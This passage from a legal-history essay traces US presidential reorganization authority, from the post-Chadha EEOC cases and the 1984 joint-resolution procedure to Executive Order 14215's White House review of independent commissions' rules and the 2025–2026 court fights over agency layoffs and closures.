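The president's reorganization authority expired in April 1981, before the Supreme Court decided *Chadha*. The immediate question was what would happen to the plans already in force.

Carter's Plan 1 of 1978 had moved enforcement of two laws from the Department of Labor to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), a five-member body that enforces laws against job discrimination. One law required equal pay for women and men, and the other prohibited age discrimination. The House rejected a resolution against the plan by 356 votes to 39, according to the Sixth Circuit in *Muller Optical Company v. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission* (1984).

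Companies accused of discrimination now argued that the veto clause made the 1977 act invalid, so the plan was void and the EEOC had no power to sue them. The insurer Allstate won with this argument in a federal court in Mississippi. The court reasoned in *EEOC v. Allstate Ins. Co.* (1983) that the plan had changed Allstate's legal position as well as the two agencies'. In June 1984 the Supreme Court dismissed the government's appeal for lack of jurisdiction, in *E.E.O.C. v. Allstate Ins. Co.* (1984). Burger and Justice O'Connor dissented because they thought the issue was important enough to hear.

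The appeals courts disagreed, mainly about severability, which is whether the rest of a statute survives when a court strikes down one part. In *Chadha*, the Supreme Court had left the rest of the immigration law in force, partly because Congress had included a clause requesting this. The 1977 act had no such clause.

The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas and neighboring states, struck the veto from the act and kept the rest. The Sixth Circuit thought it unnecessary to decide whether the veto could be separated from the rest of the act. Neither house had vetoed the 1978 plan, so the judges saw no unconstitutional action to correct.

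The Second Circuit, based in New York, had reached the opposite result in August 1984, a week before the Sixth Circuit's decision, and declared both the entire 1977 act and the 1978 plan unconstitutional. It decided that Congress would not have given the president this power without a veto. The House committee had called the veto "the key provision", and Representative Robert Drinan had warned that Congress was leaving out a severability clause on purpose, and that if the veto was invalid, the whole act would be too. Without the veto, Carter could have reorganized the government alone unless Congress passed a law to stop him.

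This is the most convincing of the three approaches. The Sixth Circuit overlooked that even an unused veto gives a president reason to avoid plans that one house might reject. The Second Circuit's test also resembles the one the Supreme Court adopted in *Alaska Airlines v. Brock* (1987), which depends on whether the statute would still work as Congress intended.

The EEOC also argued that Congress had approved the transfer afterward by giving it money to enforce the two laws. The Supreme Court had accepted a similar argument about the Shipping Board in *Swayne & Hoyt* (1937). But the appropriation acts of the 1930s had cited Roosevelt's order, while those of the 1980s mentioned the discrimination laws and not Carter's plan. The Second Circuit held that Congress must approve an unauthorized transfer in clear language, and that a spending bill is weak evidence of approval because members may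 assume that the programs they fund are lawful. The EEOC pointed to one other law that mentioned the plan, but the mention, on page 114 of 117, only canceled any part of the plan that conflicted with that law.

At the time, the EEOC had 111 age discrimination cases and 69 equal pay cases pending. To avoid disrupting them, the judges suspended their decision until December 31, 1984, so that Congress could act.

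Congress responded with a two-sentence law, which President Reagan signed on October 19. It ratified every reorganization plan that presidents had put into effect under the 1977 act or any earlier reorganization statute, along with everything that agencies had done under those plans. The law therefore also removed any doubt about plans unrelated to the EEOC, such as Truman's 1950 plan for the FTC and Kennedy's 1961 plan for the Federal Maritime Commission.

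The EEOC had sued Westinghouse over unequal pay in 1983, and the company argued that Congress could not authorize a lawsuit after it had begun. The Third Circuit rejected this argument in *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Westinghouse Electric Corp.* (1985). It relied on *Swayne & Hoyt* and reasoned that the company's duty to pay women equally had not changed. Westinghouse would otherwise have had to answer to the Department of Labor for the same conduct.

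The episode makes it riskier for a president to reorganize first and rely on later funding. The 1978 plan had overwhelming support in the House and had been in force for five years, but one appeals court still held it void. Congress passed a law to save it within two months because few members objected to the transfer. A Congress divided over absorbing a commission might not pass such a law.

### The procedure of 1984

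Brooks and Representative Frank Horton had meanwhile sponsored a bill to make future plans constitutional. It became the Reorganization Act Amendments of 1984, under which a plan took effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it and the president signed the resolution. Because a joint resolution is enacted in the same way as a bill, this procedure met both requirements of *Chadha*.

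As set out in the U.S. Code (2010), the procedure had six stages:

1. The president sends the plan to both houses on the same day, while both are in session. A message with the plan explains the savings or costs and gives a timetable for carrying it out.
2. On the next day of session at the latest, the chairs of the responsible House and Senate committees, or members they choose, introduce a resolution approving the plan.
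3. The committees have 75 days to make a recommendation. If a committee does nothing, the resolution leaves it automatically and becomes available for a vote.
4. Any member may then move to take up the resolution, and the house votes on this motion without debate.
5. Members debate the resolution for at most ten hours and cannot amend it. They then vote, and a simple majority is enough.
6. If both houses pass the resolution within 90 days of receiving the plan, it goes to the president. If either house has not acted by then, the plan fails.

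Breaks of more than three days did not count toward the 90 days. The president could change the plan during the first 60 days, unless a committee had already agreed to report the resolution, and could withdraw the plan at any time in the 90 days. This gave members some chance to bargain, although they could not amend the plan themselves. Congress added the timetable requirement because the General Accounting Office had found that agencies reorganized under the 1977 act often began work without enough staff, money or office space.

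The ban on abolishing or transferring independent regulatory agencies remained. Plans could also no longer create an agency outside the existing departments and independent agencies, a rule that would have prevented Kennedy from creating the Federal Maritime Commission by plan.

President Reagan signed the amendments on November 8, 1984, and the authority expired 53 days later, on December 31. He could not have sent a plan in that time, because the president could deliver one only while both houses were in session, and Congress had adjourned for the year on October 12, the day after the Senate passed the bill. The procedure has therefore never been tested in practice.

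### How many votes a plan needed

The table compares the rules of 1939, 1949 and 1984 with those for an ordinary bill, applying them all to a Congress of the present size. It assumes that all 435 representatives and 100 senators vote, that the president supports the plan, and that the vice president breaks a tie in the Senate in its favor. For an ordinary bill, it counts the 60 votes that senators usually need to end debate.

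| Rules | Votes that supporters need | Votes that opponents need | If neither house votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1939 act | 218 representatives or 50 senators | 218 representatives and 51 senators | The plan takes effect |
| 1949 act | 218 representatives and 50 senators | 218 representatives or 51 senators | The plan takes effect |
| 1984 amendments | 218 representatives and 50 senators | 218 representatives or 51 senators | The plan fails |
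| Ordinary bill | 218 representatives and 60 senators | 218 representatives or 41 senators | The bill fails |

Suppose 230 representatives and 45 senators support a plan. It takes effect under the 1939 act, because the House will not join the Senate in rejecting it. It fails under the 1949 rules, under the 1984 rules, and as an ordinary bill. If ten more senators support it, it also succeeds under the 1949 and 1984 rules, but it still fails as an ordinary bill because the remaining 45 senators can refuse to end debate.

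The 1949 and 1984 rules lead to the same result when everyone votes, but they can differ when some members don't. If 40 senators vote for a plan, 48 vote against it and 12 don't vote, the plan fails under the 1984 rules but survives in the Senate under the 1949 act, which required 51 votes to block it.

The Congressional Research Service describes the 1984 process as harder for a president than the legislative veto but easier than the regular legislative process. Its advantage over an ordinary bill is mostly in the Senate, where the ten-hour limit on debate prevents a minority from filibustering a plan. The process also prevents a hostile committee from blocking a plan by not acting on it. But each house adopted these procedures as its own rules and can change them at any time, so they would not bind a majority determined to avoid a vote.

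### Why the power lapsed, and whether to revive it

Maria Ponomarenko, a law professor at the University of Texas, disputes the usual account that *Chadha* ended presidential reorganization. Her article, *Revisiting Presidential Reorganization*, is described in Legal History Blog's *Ponomarenko on Executive Reorganization* (2026). She examined the 115 plans that presidents proposed between 1939 and 1984. In her view, plans were never the main way to restructure the government, but they helped with changes that had majority support yet would have stalled in the ordinary process.

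Ponomarenko argues that the power could have survived *Chadha*, because Congress and the Reagan administration soon found a workable substitute, the 1984 approval procedure. She thinks it ended because politicians and scholars lost interest in formal restructuring and turned to looser ways of coordinating agencies, which promised the same benefits at a lower cost.

The dates support her, since the authority expired two years before *Chadha*. Reagan had not made its renewal a priority, and he did not ask for it again after 1984. In 1988 Congress provided for a national commission to review the structure of the executive branch if the next president chose to set one up. President George H. W. Bush did not, and the provision lapsed. In 1995 Congress revived the plan procedure for a single reorganization of surface transportation programs in the Department of Transportation, which shows that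 it could bring the procedure back when members saw a use for it. The Congressional Research Service wrote in 2001 that critics had come to dismiss reorganization as "box shuffling".

*Chadha* also weakened presidents less than it might seem. The 1977 act already required committee chairs to introduce a resolution against every plan, so a president could no longer count on a plan taking effect because members overlooked it. All ten of Carter's plans took effect, but none was a major reorganization. The table suggests that a plan with majority support in both houses would have passed under either system.

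Still, *Chadha* probably did some damage, because it removed the advantage the president had when Congress did nothing, which had been the power's main attraction since 1932. The Congressional Research Service describes a decline that began earlier, in which Congress responded to each disputed plan with another restriction, until the 1977 act was "a mere shadow" of the 1949 one. For commissions, the 1977 ban mattered more than *Chadha*, because it had already prevented presidents from absorbing them whole by plan.

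Ponomarenko wants Congress to restore the power with a fast-track vote. She argues that informal coordination cannot always replace a change in structure, and that under present law it is easier to destroy an agency's capacity than to build it. She recognizes that presidents already have a great deal of power, but responds that a fast-track plan requires the approval of both houses, while an executive order requires no vote. The reviewer for Notice & Comment's *Ad Law Reading Room*, a series on new scholarship, found this convincing. A student article in the Fordham Law Review, *Reorganizing the Administrative State* (2026), proposes a permanent reorganization statute that would also give courts clearer guidance for reviewing what presidents do.

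The comparison with executive orders is persuasive only if presidents would use plans in place of orders. A president who can already weaken an agency by order might keep doing so and use plans for changes that require a statute. The 1984 rules also would not help much with building capacity, because they prevent a plan from creating a freestanding agency or giving any agency a new function. Congress would have to loosen those restrictions to get the benefit Ponomarenko describes. It could also loosen the ban that protects commissions, as a House bill introduced in 2025 would do. A president could then propose a plan to absorb a commission, and the plan would need 218 votes in the House and 50 in the Senate.

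## 1981–2026: White House review of commission rules and Executive Order 14215

In February 1981, two months before the president's reorganization authority expired, Ronald Reagan issued Executive Order 12291, which controlled agencies through their rules without changing their structure. It required most agencies to regulate only if the likely benefits to society outweighed the costs, and to send OMB an analysis of every major rule. OMB's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviewed the draft rules.

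President Clinton replaced that order in September 1993 with Executive Order 12866, which is still in force. An agency must send OIRA each "significant" draft rule and normally may not publish it until OIRA finishes its review. If the two cannot agree, the president can settle the dispute.

Reagan and Clinton both exempted the independent regulatory agencies from White House review of their rules. Clinton did require them to give the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) a yearly plan of their most important rules, so OIRA knew what the SEC, for example, intended to regulate but did not review its drafts.

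The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, gives three possible reasons for the exemption: presidents lacked the power to review these rules, respected the commissions' independence, or feared losing in court. The Congressional Research Service reports in *OMB Issues New CRA Guidance, Potentially Changing Relationship with Independent Agencies* that most observers attribute Reagan's decision to respect for Congress's choice to make the agencies independent. The official view was that presidents had the power. Justice Department lawyers told Reagan's budget director in 1981 that he could include the commissions, and Clinton's lawyers agreed. But in 2009 the department warned OMB that including them might be "legally controversial", so legal risk probably played some part later.

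Clinton did apply the review to the Social Security Administration, although Congress had given its commissioner a six-year term and protection from dismissal. In 1995 the Justice Department advised that OIRA could still review the agency's rules, but that the president might not be able to order the commissioner to adopt a particular policy.

### The Justice Department's opinion of 2019

In October 2019, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the president on the law, concluded in *Extending Regulatory Review Under Executive Order 12866 to Independent Regulatory Agencies* that the president could end all commissions' exemption from White House review of their rules.

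The opinion starts from the president's duty to see that the laws are carried out, which requires some supervision of everyone who does that work. It also relies on the Constitution's Opinions Clause, which lets the president demand written opinions from the heads of executive departments about their duties. The lawyers considered commissions to be departments for this purpose, so the president could demand an analysis of a draft rule from a commission.

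In *Humphrey's Executor*, then still good law, the Supreme Court had written that the FTC must be free from executive control. The lawyers answered that the Court had ruled only on when a president could dismiss a commissioner, and that its broader language was not binding. They also argued that a president cannot dismiss someone for neglect of duty without first checking that person's work.

The lawyers then went through the other features of independence and found none that ruled out review. A commission with staggered terms and a partisan cap still votes on its rules. Review does not cover lawsuits, so it does not affect an agency's right to use its own lawyers. Some statutes let commissions send budget requests or testimony to Congress without OMB's approval, but none of them mentions rules. The lawyers inferred that Congress had left OIRA free to review rules. Congress had forbidden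 review when it wanted to, as in a 2011 spending law that barred OMB from using its funds to review orders on the marketing of farm products.

Much of the opinion's argument depends on its description of review as a "power of consultation". According to the opinion, OIRA can ask a commission to reconsider but cannot reject its final decision, and a commission's own statute prevails wherever it conflicts with the order. The opinion cites only seven formal returns of drafts between 1994 and 2000, and 28 from July 2001 to October 2019, out of thousands that OIRA reviewed. These low numbers are weak evidence of restraint, because agencies that expect to lose an argument can revise or withdraw a draft before OIRA returns it.

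The department did not publish the opinion for more than a year, and President Trump did not act on it in his first term. OMB took a smaller step in 2019 by telling commissions to let OIRA decide which of their rules were "major" under the Congressional Review Act, a law that helps Congress overturn new rules. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization, asked at the time what OIRA could do if a commission ignored it and sent a rule to be published, and nobody had a clear answer.

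### The provisions of Executive Order 14215

Trump ended the exemption on February 18, 2025, with Executive Order 14215, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (2025). Its stated policy is presidential "supervision and control of the entire executive branch", which goes further than consultation.

Section 3 requires commissions to submit significant draft rules to OIRA. It also covers the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law.

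Under section 4, OMB's director sets performance standards for the heads of independent agencies and reports to the president on how well they meet them. The order counts every commissioner as a head, not just the chair. Many commissioners still had removal protection when Trump signed it, and a record of missed targets could have helped him dismiss one for "inefficiency".

Section 5 concerns apportionment, the process by which OMB releases money that Congress has appropriated. OMB usually releases it in portions, divided by period or activity, and an agency may not spend more than has been released. The order directs OMB to adjust these portions to advance the president's priorities. OMB may even forbid a commission to spend money on a particular activity or project, if the restriction is lawful.

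Suppose Congress gives the FTC one sum for all its work, and three of five commissioners vote to study how landlords set rents. OMB could release the money on condition that the FTC spend none of it on the study. The vote would stand, but the commission could not pay anyone to do the work. OMB would come close to taking over the division of money among major programs, a power that Truman's 1950 plan reserved to the whole commission. Section 5 of the order requires OMB to consult only the chair. The FTC could object that the 1950 plan has the force of law, or that the Impoundment Control Act of 1974 limits a president's power to withhold funds because of a policy disagreement.

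Section 6 requires the chairs to coordinate policy regularly with OMB and with the president's councils on domestic and economic policy, and to send their strategic plans to OMB for clearance. Each agency must also create a post of White House liaison, held by a political appointee. The order gives the other commissioners no part in these consultations.

Section 7 makes the legal opinions of the president and the attorney general binding on all executive branch employees. No employee may present a conflicting interpretation as the position of the United States, in a rule or in court, without permission. The order uses a statutory definition of "employee" that includes officers, so Section 7 seems to cover commissioners. An FTC lawyer could still file a case without the Justice Department, but could not argue for the commission's reading of the law if the attorney general had rejected it.

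The order treats the Federal Reserve differently from the other agencies by exempting monetary policy, such as decisions on interest rates, while covering the Federal Reserve Board's supervision and regulation of banks. The same governors do both jobs. Insurance Journal (2025) quoted the legal scholar Peter Shane's objection that members of the Fed "cannot be half-fired, half-empowered". Reviewing only the bank rules is workable, because OIRA can read a draft on bank capital without seeing anything about interest rates. But section 4's performance standards apply to people, so a president's displeasure with governors over bank rules could affect how they vote on rates.

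### How a draft rule on fusion machines went through review

On July 24, 2025, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sent OIRA a proposed rule on fusion machines, devices that release energy by joining atomic nuclei. Three months earlier, OIRA's acting administrator, Clark, had explained the new procedure to the commissions in a memo, *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025), which gave them four days to comply fully.

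A commission first lists its planned rules, and OIRA decides which are significant. A rule is significant if it may affect the economy by $100 million or more in a year, or if it raises new legal or policy issues connected with the president's priorities. The second test could cover almost any rule that interests the White House. Guidance documents, in which an agency explains how it reads the law, can also be significant. If OIRA finds that a draft is not significant, the commission may publish it.

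For a significant rule, the commission submits to OIRA a complete draft that represents the agency's view, with any required analysis of costs and benefits. Commissioners may vote on whether to send it. Unless a statute requires disclosure, they may not reveal the draft's contents, even in a statement explaining their vote. A commissioner who opposes the draft therefore cannot warn the public about it until OIRA finishes its review.

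OIRA next circulates the draft to other agencies and White House policy offices, which check it against the statute, the evidence and the president's priorities. Other agencies must send their comments through OIRA, and nobody may share the draft with Congress. Companies and members of the public can ask OIRA for a meeting to give their views. OIRA publishes the date of each meeting, the attendees' names and any documents they handed over.

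The reviewers send their comments to the commission, which can revise the draft or defend it. Most changes happen at this stage. If the commission keeps defending the draft, more senior officials take up the dispute, which can reach the president. OIRA can also return the draft with a public letter, and Clark lists inconsistency with the president's "policies and priorities" as one of the grounds for doing so.

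Review normally lasts up to 90 days. Executive Order 12866 allows OMB's director to add 30 days, but it sets no limit on extensions requested by the agency head. A chair who wants to please the president could use such requests to hold back a rule that the other members support. OIRA finished reviewing the fusion rule on February 20, 2026, after 211 days, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) Tracker for Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2026).

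When OIRA finishes, the commission adopts any changes in a single vote. Clark told commissions to revise their voting procedures so that they publish the version OIRA reviewed. If the members make a substantive change after that, they must submit the draft again.

The need to resubmit is hard to reconcile with rule by majority vote. Reviewers might persuade the NRC's staff to drop a safety test from a draft, and three of the five commissioners might then vote to restore it. That is the majority the statute requires, but the commissioners cannot publish the rule until OIRA clears the change. If one of the three leaves office during the wait, they lose their majority.

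The public can then comment on the proposed rule, for about 30 days on average at the NRC. After the commission answers the comments, OIRA reviews the final rule as well.

Outsiders can learn only part of what happened during a review. OIRA's public log gives a rule's title, dates and outcome, such as "concluded with change", but not its text. Once the commission has published the rule, anyone can request the draft it first submitted and the letters between senior officials. Most other exchanges stay confidential. A company could compare the draft with the published rule and see that a safety test had been removed, but it might not learn who wanted it removed or why.

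### The first reviews

Under the memo, each commission had to submit drafts and name a senior official, usually a political appointee, to be responsible for its rules. Clark recommended that a career official coordinate the work. Commissions also had to change any internal policy that interfered with review, unless a statute required the policy. Clark told them to follow another Trump order too, which requires agencies to identify ten existing rules to repeal for each new one. He said separate guidance on performance standards, spending and consultation would come later.

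On May 22, 2025, OIRA completed its first review of an FCC rule since 1982, according to Ballotpedia's *Completed OIRA review of federal administrative agency rules*. The draft rule concerned the bodies that check whether radio devices meet FCC standards. OIRA completed 450 reviews for all agencies in 2025.

The NRC's record is longer. By September 1, 2026, OIRA had completed 20 reviews of NRC rules, none in 2025, and four drafts were pending. The table groups these drafts by the year the NRC sent them.

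| NRC drafts | Sent in 2025 | Sent in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number sent to OIRA | 4 | 20 |
| Reviews completed by September 1, 2026 | 3 | 17 |
| Average length of completed reviews | 156 days | 47 days |
| Longest completed review | 211 days | 104 days |
| Longest pending review | 358 days | 46 days |

OIRA and the NRC may have become used to the procedure. But the rules sent in 2026 were also more to the president's liking. In Executive Order 14300 of May 2025, Trump had told the NRC to overhaul its regulations, and many of the later drafts have titles such as "Reducing Barriers to Medical Use Licensing". According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review*, a memo by Clark in October 2025 also cut OIRA's maximum review time for drafts that loosen or repeal rules from 120 days to 28, or to 14 if the old rule was plainly unlawful.

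Those limits cannot explain the whole difference, since 11 of the 17 completed reviews from 2026 lasted longer than 28 days. Still, the October memo openly makes the length of a review depend on whether the rule tightens or loosens regulation, so a commission should expect to wait longer to regulate more strictly than to repeal a rule.

### The suit over the Federal Election Commission

The Democratic Party's three national committees sued over section 7 soon after Trump signed the order. They had particular reason to worry about the FEC, which enforces campaign finance law against both parties. Congress gave it six members, allowed no more than three from one party, and required four votes for its most important decisions, so neither party alone can use it against the other. The committees feared that the president could bypass these limits by telling the commissioners what the law meant.

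The plaintiffs asked the court to declare the FEC's independent structure constitutional and to prohibit the use of section 7 against the commission. Judge Amir Ali of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed the suit on June 3, 2025, in *Democratic National Committee, et al. v. Donald J. Trump, et al* (2025).

The first request failed because the government's lawyers said they were not challenging the statute that created the FEC, which left the court with no dispute to decide.

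The second failed because federal courts can hear a case only if the plaintiff has suffered concrete harm or soon will. Neither the president nor the attorney general had issued an opinion on campaign finance law, and their lawyers knew of no plan to do so. The commissioners, who came from both parties, told the court they would keep using their own judgment.

The committees replied that the order was already harming them because they were not asking the FEC for advice they would otherwise have sought, and were avoiding campaign tactics that might attract a complaint. Ali accepted that a loss of the FEC's independence would be an "immense threat" to democratic elections. But he was bound by *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), in which the Supreme Court held that people cannot create an injury by spending money to guard against something that may never happen.

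The judge did not rule on whether section 7 is lawful, and he invited the committees to return if circumstances changed. It would help them that the government's lawyers agreed that an opinion contradicting the FEC's reading of the law, or an announced plan to issue one, would be enough of an injury for a suit. The lawyers also helped them by saying that section 7 operates only through formal legal opinions, not private messages to commissioners. This offers little protection against informal pressure, because if a commissioner changes a vote after a phone call, there is no formal opinion to challenge.

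### Consultation or control

Commissions regulate many of the same companies as departments do, and somebody has to notice when their rules conflict. That is a reason to review commission rules even if the president does not control the whole executive branch. Before 2025, no executive order required commissions to compare a rule's costs with its benefits. The American Bar Association and the Administrative Conference had long accepted that presidents could extend the review to commissions. Datla and Revesz had accepted this too, although they otherwise take the statutory protections of commissions seriously. Social Security has long taken part in OIRA review, which suggests that an agency can do so without losing its separate character.

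The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) revives the Brownlow Committee's argument that regulators should answer to voters through the president. White House review of rules provides some of that accountability without moving a commission into an executive department, but voters can hardly hold a president responsible for changes that OIRA keeps confidential.

Supporters also point to early results. Graham Owens of Americans for Prosperity, a group that campaigns for less regulation, writes in *OMB Final Accounting for 2025 Shows Incredible Regulatory Reduction Results* that two independent agencies cut regulatory costs by $4.6 billion in fiscal 2025, and he asks Congress to make the review permanent by statute. The figure is evidence that the agencies deregulated, but not that review improved their decisions, which would require knowing what benefits the public lost when the rules were removed.

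Critics object that Congress gave these decisions to the commissioners. A critic quoted by Government Executive (2026) said the aim was to make sure "the White House is the one making the calls". Jane Rueger, a lawyer at Perkins Coie, which Trump has penalized, warned in Insurance Journal that another layer of review could delay the highly technical work of agencies such as the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission.

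Both sides could accept that a president may ask a commission to explain its draft and may comment on it. They disagree about what happens if the commission considers the comments and rejects them. In the 2019 opinion, the Justice Department defended review on the ground that the commission still made the final decision. Elena Kagan, later a Supreme Court justice, had similarly written as a professor that the Opinions Clause supports such review as long as agency officials make the final decision.

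Executive Order 14215 and Clark's memo make that defense harder. A commission cannot publish a rule before OIRA finishes reviewing it, cannot amend the reviewed text without resubmitting it, and cannot adopt a legal interpretation that the attorney general has rejected. The members still formally decide, and OIRA cannot issue a rule in their place. But OIRA can stop them from issuing one for as long as the review lasts, which is close to a veto when a commission wants to act. The 2019 opinion also examined only the review of rules, so it offers no direct support for OMB's new control over spending or for binding legal opinions.

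A commission's best defense against White House review is a specific statute. Executive Order 12866 allows an agency to publish a rule before the review ends if the law requires it, so a firm deadline set by Congress would override an unfinished review. A statute that only calls an agency "independent" would probably not be enough, because the Justice Department insists on clear language.

### What remains of a commission's insulation

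The table compares the main parts of insulation before and after the order for a commission such as the FTC, whose statute does not mention White House review.

| Part of insulation | Before February 2025 | Under the order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Issuing rules | Commission decides when to publish | OIRA must finish its review first |
| Spending appropriated money | OMB releases it | OMB may also bar its use for particular activities |
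| Interpreting the law | Commission adopts its own reading | The president or attorney general can impose another |
| Starting investigations and lawsuits | Commission decides | Commission decides, if it has the money |
| Deciding individual cases | Commissioners vote | Commissioners vote, but binding legal opinions apply |
| Terms, partisan cap and place outside the departments | Set by statute | Unchanged |

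The order weakens the commissions more when they make general policy than when they deal with particular companies, so a commission can avoid some review by working through individual cases. The FTC can still develop the meaning of "unfair" this way, as it did in the 1930s, without OIRA seeing its decisions in advance. But the method is slow, and the attorney general could end it with one opinion on what "unfair" means.

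For its first 16 months, the order had an enforcement gap. The 2019 opinion had left open whether a president could lawfully dismiss a commissioner for refusing to submit a rule, so a determined majority might have published rules without OIRA review and kept their jobs. That became much less likely in June 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled six to three against removal protection, as Hsu and Totenberg (2026) reported in *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*. At most commissions, the president can now replace members who refuse to submit rules.

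## 2025–2026: Folding agencies together without a plan power, and the bill to restore it

Executive Order 14215 put the commissions' rules under White House review but left every commission where it was. A week earlier, on February 11, 2025, Trump had signed Executive Order 14210, which told agency heads to plan large layoffs and find offices and programs they could close. They were to use the staffing levels of a government shutdown as a guide, according to the *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump* case page of NRDC, an environmental group that sued over the order.

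Agencies sent their plans to OMB and to the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal employment. Congress had no vote on them because the procedure for such votes had expired in 1984.

An agency can lay off employees under personnel law, without reorganization authority. But a large enough layoff can have much the same effect as abolishing part of the agency. If the FTC dismissed every lawyer who handles privacy cases, the statute would still let it bring those cases, but nobody would be left to do so. Opponents of the order had to persuade the courts that cuts this large were a reorganization, which requires authorization from Congress, and not just staff management.

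### *AFGE v. Trump*

The American Federation of Government Employees (AFGE) sued on April 28, 2025, along with other unions, nonprofits, cities and counties. Most of the agencies they sued were already under the president's direction, but one, the National Labor Relations Board, was an independent commission.

Judge Susan Illston of the federal district court in San Francisco paused the layoffs on May 9 and issued a preliminary injunction on May 22. She reasoned that Congress creates agencies, funds them and gives them duties by statute, so an agency may not disregard those duties by reorganizing or laying off staff on a large scale. She also reasoned that the president could not start a reorganization of that size without Congress.

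Illston relied heavily on history. She noted that George W. Bush, Obama and Trump himself had all tried and failed to get reorganization powers from Congress (The Washington Times, 2025). She wrote that to accept the government's position, she would have to find that "nine presidents and twenty-one Congresses" had misunderstood the separation of powers. She added that nothing prevented Trump from asking Congress again (JURIST, *US Supreme Court stays injunction blocking Trump's federal agency reorganization*, 2025).

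This history is good evidence that presidents thought they needed authority from Congress to move functions between agencies or to abolish them. It is weaker evidence about layoffs, because the reorganization acts never limited the number of federal employees.

The Solicitor General (2025) used that difference when he applied to the Supreme Court for the government. He described the order as an instruction to plan "lawful reductions" in staff, and called it indefensible to require explicit permission from Congress for that. The Ninth Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court for the western states, had already sided with Illston, two to one. Judge William Fletcher wrote that the president has no constitutional power to reorganize the executive branch on his own and that Congress had not delegated any to him.

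On July 8, 2025, the Supreme Court stayed the injunction in *Trump v. American Federation of Government Employees* (2025). The Court thought the government would probably succeed in arguing that the order and its implementing memorandum were lawful. Justice Sotomayor agreed to the stay because both documents required agencies to act consistently with the law. Justice Jackson dissented, arguing that Illston had examined the evidence thoroughly and that her injunction only preserved existing arrangements while the case continued.

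The justices expressed "no view on the legality" of any agency's plan and didn't decide whether a president may transfer a function or abolish an agency without Congress. An instruction to make lawful plans is lawful almost by definition, so the stay gives little guidance on how far an agency can go. The stay is also temporary and, according to SCOTUSblog's *Trump v. American Federation of Government Employees*, lasts until the Ninth Circuit decides the appeal and the Supreme Court has dealt with any further request for review.

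The government then argued that the stay had effectively ended the case, but Illston disagreed. On July 18 she ordered the government to hand over the agencies' plans, and in September she refused to dismiss the suit, according to Law360's *American Federation Of Government Employees, AFL-CIO et al v. Trump et al*. The Ninth Circuit upheld the order to produce the plans, but on September 25 put it on hold while it considered requests for a rehearing, as Bloomberg Government's *Federal Appeals Court Delays Trump's Production of Layoff Plans* (2025) reported. The delay helped the administration because opponents would struggle to prove the plans unlawful without reading them.

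### Cuts that specific statutes stopped

After the stay, the unions did best when they could cite a law restricting a particular cut. Congress passed one on November 12, 2025, as Section 120 of the law that ended a government shutdown. It barred agencies from carrying out layoffs through January 30, 2026. In December, according to AFGE, Illston enforced it by ordering the administration to rescind layoff notices at the State Department, the Small Business Administration and the General Services Administration.

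The unions won again in a dispute over the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which has a single head and is part of the Department of Homeland Security. The department decided in December 2025 to cut FEMA's staff sharply. The unions added this decision to their lawsuit, arguing, as Democracy Forward put it, that Congress had protected FEMA's independence within the department. A law passed after Hurricane Katrina forbids the secretary to substantially reduce FEMA's functions or its ability to perform them.

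Illston ruled on September 11, 2026, that the department had broken the law by taking control of FEMA's staffing and ordering a plan to eliminate roughly half of its jobs. She also penalized the government because officials deleted Signal messages about the cuts. At the end of September, the two sides were negotiating a settlement and had until October 9 to report on a remedy. AFGE, which has an interest in the case looking successful, reports that agencies never carried out most of the layoffs that Illston paused in May 2025.

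In October 2026, another judge, Vince Chhabria, blocked the Department of Agriculture from moving about 2,600 employees or closing the affected offices while a lawsuit continues, Heckman (2026) reports in *A judge just put USDA's employee relocation plans on ice*. The department's reorganization plan was to move staff from the Washington area to regional hubs and to close or shrink other offices. Chhabria found that the plan probably amounted to "reprogramming" prohibited by the department's spending law, according to Law360's *Unions, Nonprofits Get USDA Reorganization Plan Blocked*. Reprogramming means using money within an appropriation for something other than what Congress was told it would pay for.

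These rulings suggest that a specific prohibition is much more useful in court than a broad principle, even for an agency inside a department. They don't establish the principle in Illston's first injunction, that a president needs Congress's approval for any large reorganization. A spending restriction is less durable than FEMA's protection because it usually expires with the annual law that contains it.

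### Moving work by agreement, and closing an agency in practice

Federal agencies can also move work by agreement. The Economy Act lets one agency pay another to provide services. Congress passed it in 1932 as part of the same law that gave Hoover his reorganization power. In 2025 the Department of Education began using interagency agreements to have other departments, mainly the Department of Labor, run many of its programs.

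An agreement of this kind moves the work but not the legal power. The secretary of education remains responsible for the programs, and a later secretary could take the work back. In July 2026, members of both parties objected to the changes and pressed the department to disclose their cost (Heckman 2026, *Education reorganization faces bipartisan pushback, as lawmakers push to disclose price tag*). A department spokesperson called it "downright malpractice" to reject the changes before they had a chance to show results.

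A commission could make such agreements too. The FTC's chair, for instance, might pay the Department of Justice to investigate mergers for the commission. The commissioners would still have to vote on each case, because the statute gives them that decision. But they would depend on evidence gathered by the attorney general's employees, much as the judges in the Brownlow Committee's plan would have depended on a department's staff. The other commissioners might object that so large a contract was a policy decision for the whole commission rather than routine management.

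A president can also close an agency in practice while its statute remains in force. In early 2025 the administration placed most employees of the US Agency for International Development on leave and ordered its overseas staff home. AFGE and other groups sued, arguing that a president cannot close an agency that Congress created and funded. A judge dismissed the case in July 2025 for lack of jurisdiction. The appeals court in Washington heard the appeal in April 2026 and had not decided it by early October. Other judges blocked planned layoffs at Voice of America, the government's international broadcaster.

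An informal closure is therefore legally risky but fast. Even if the aid agency's employees eventually win in court, many will have spent more than a year in other jobs. A court order restoring the agency's budget will not bring them back, and the agency cannot quickly replace staff with years of experience.

### Independent bodies the administration tried to absorb or close

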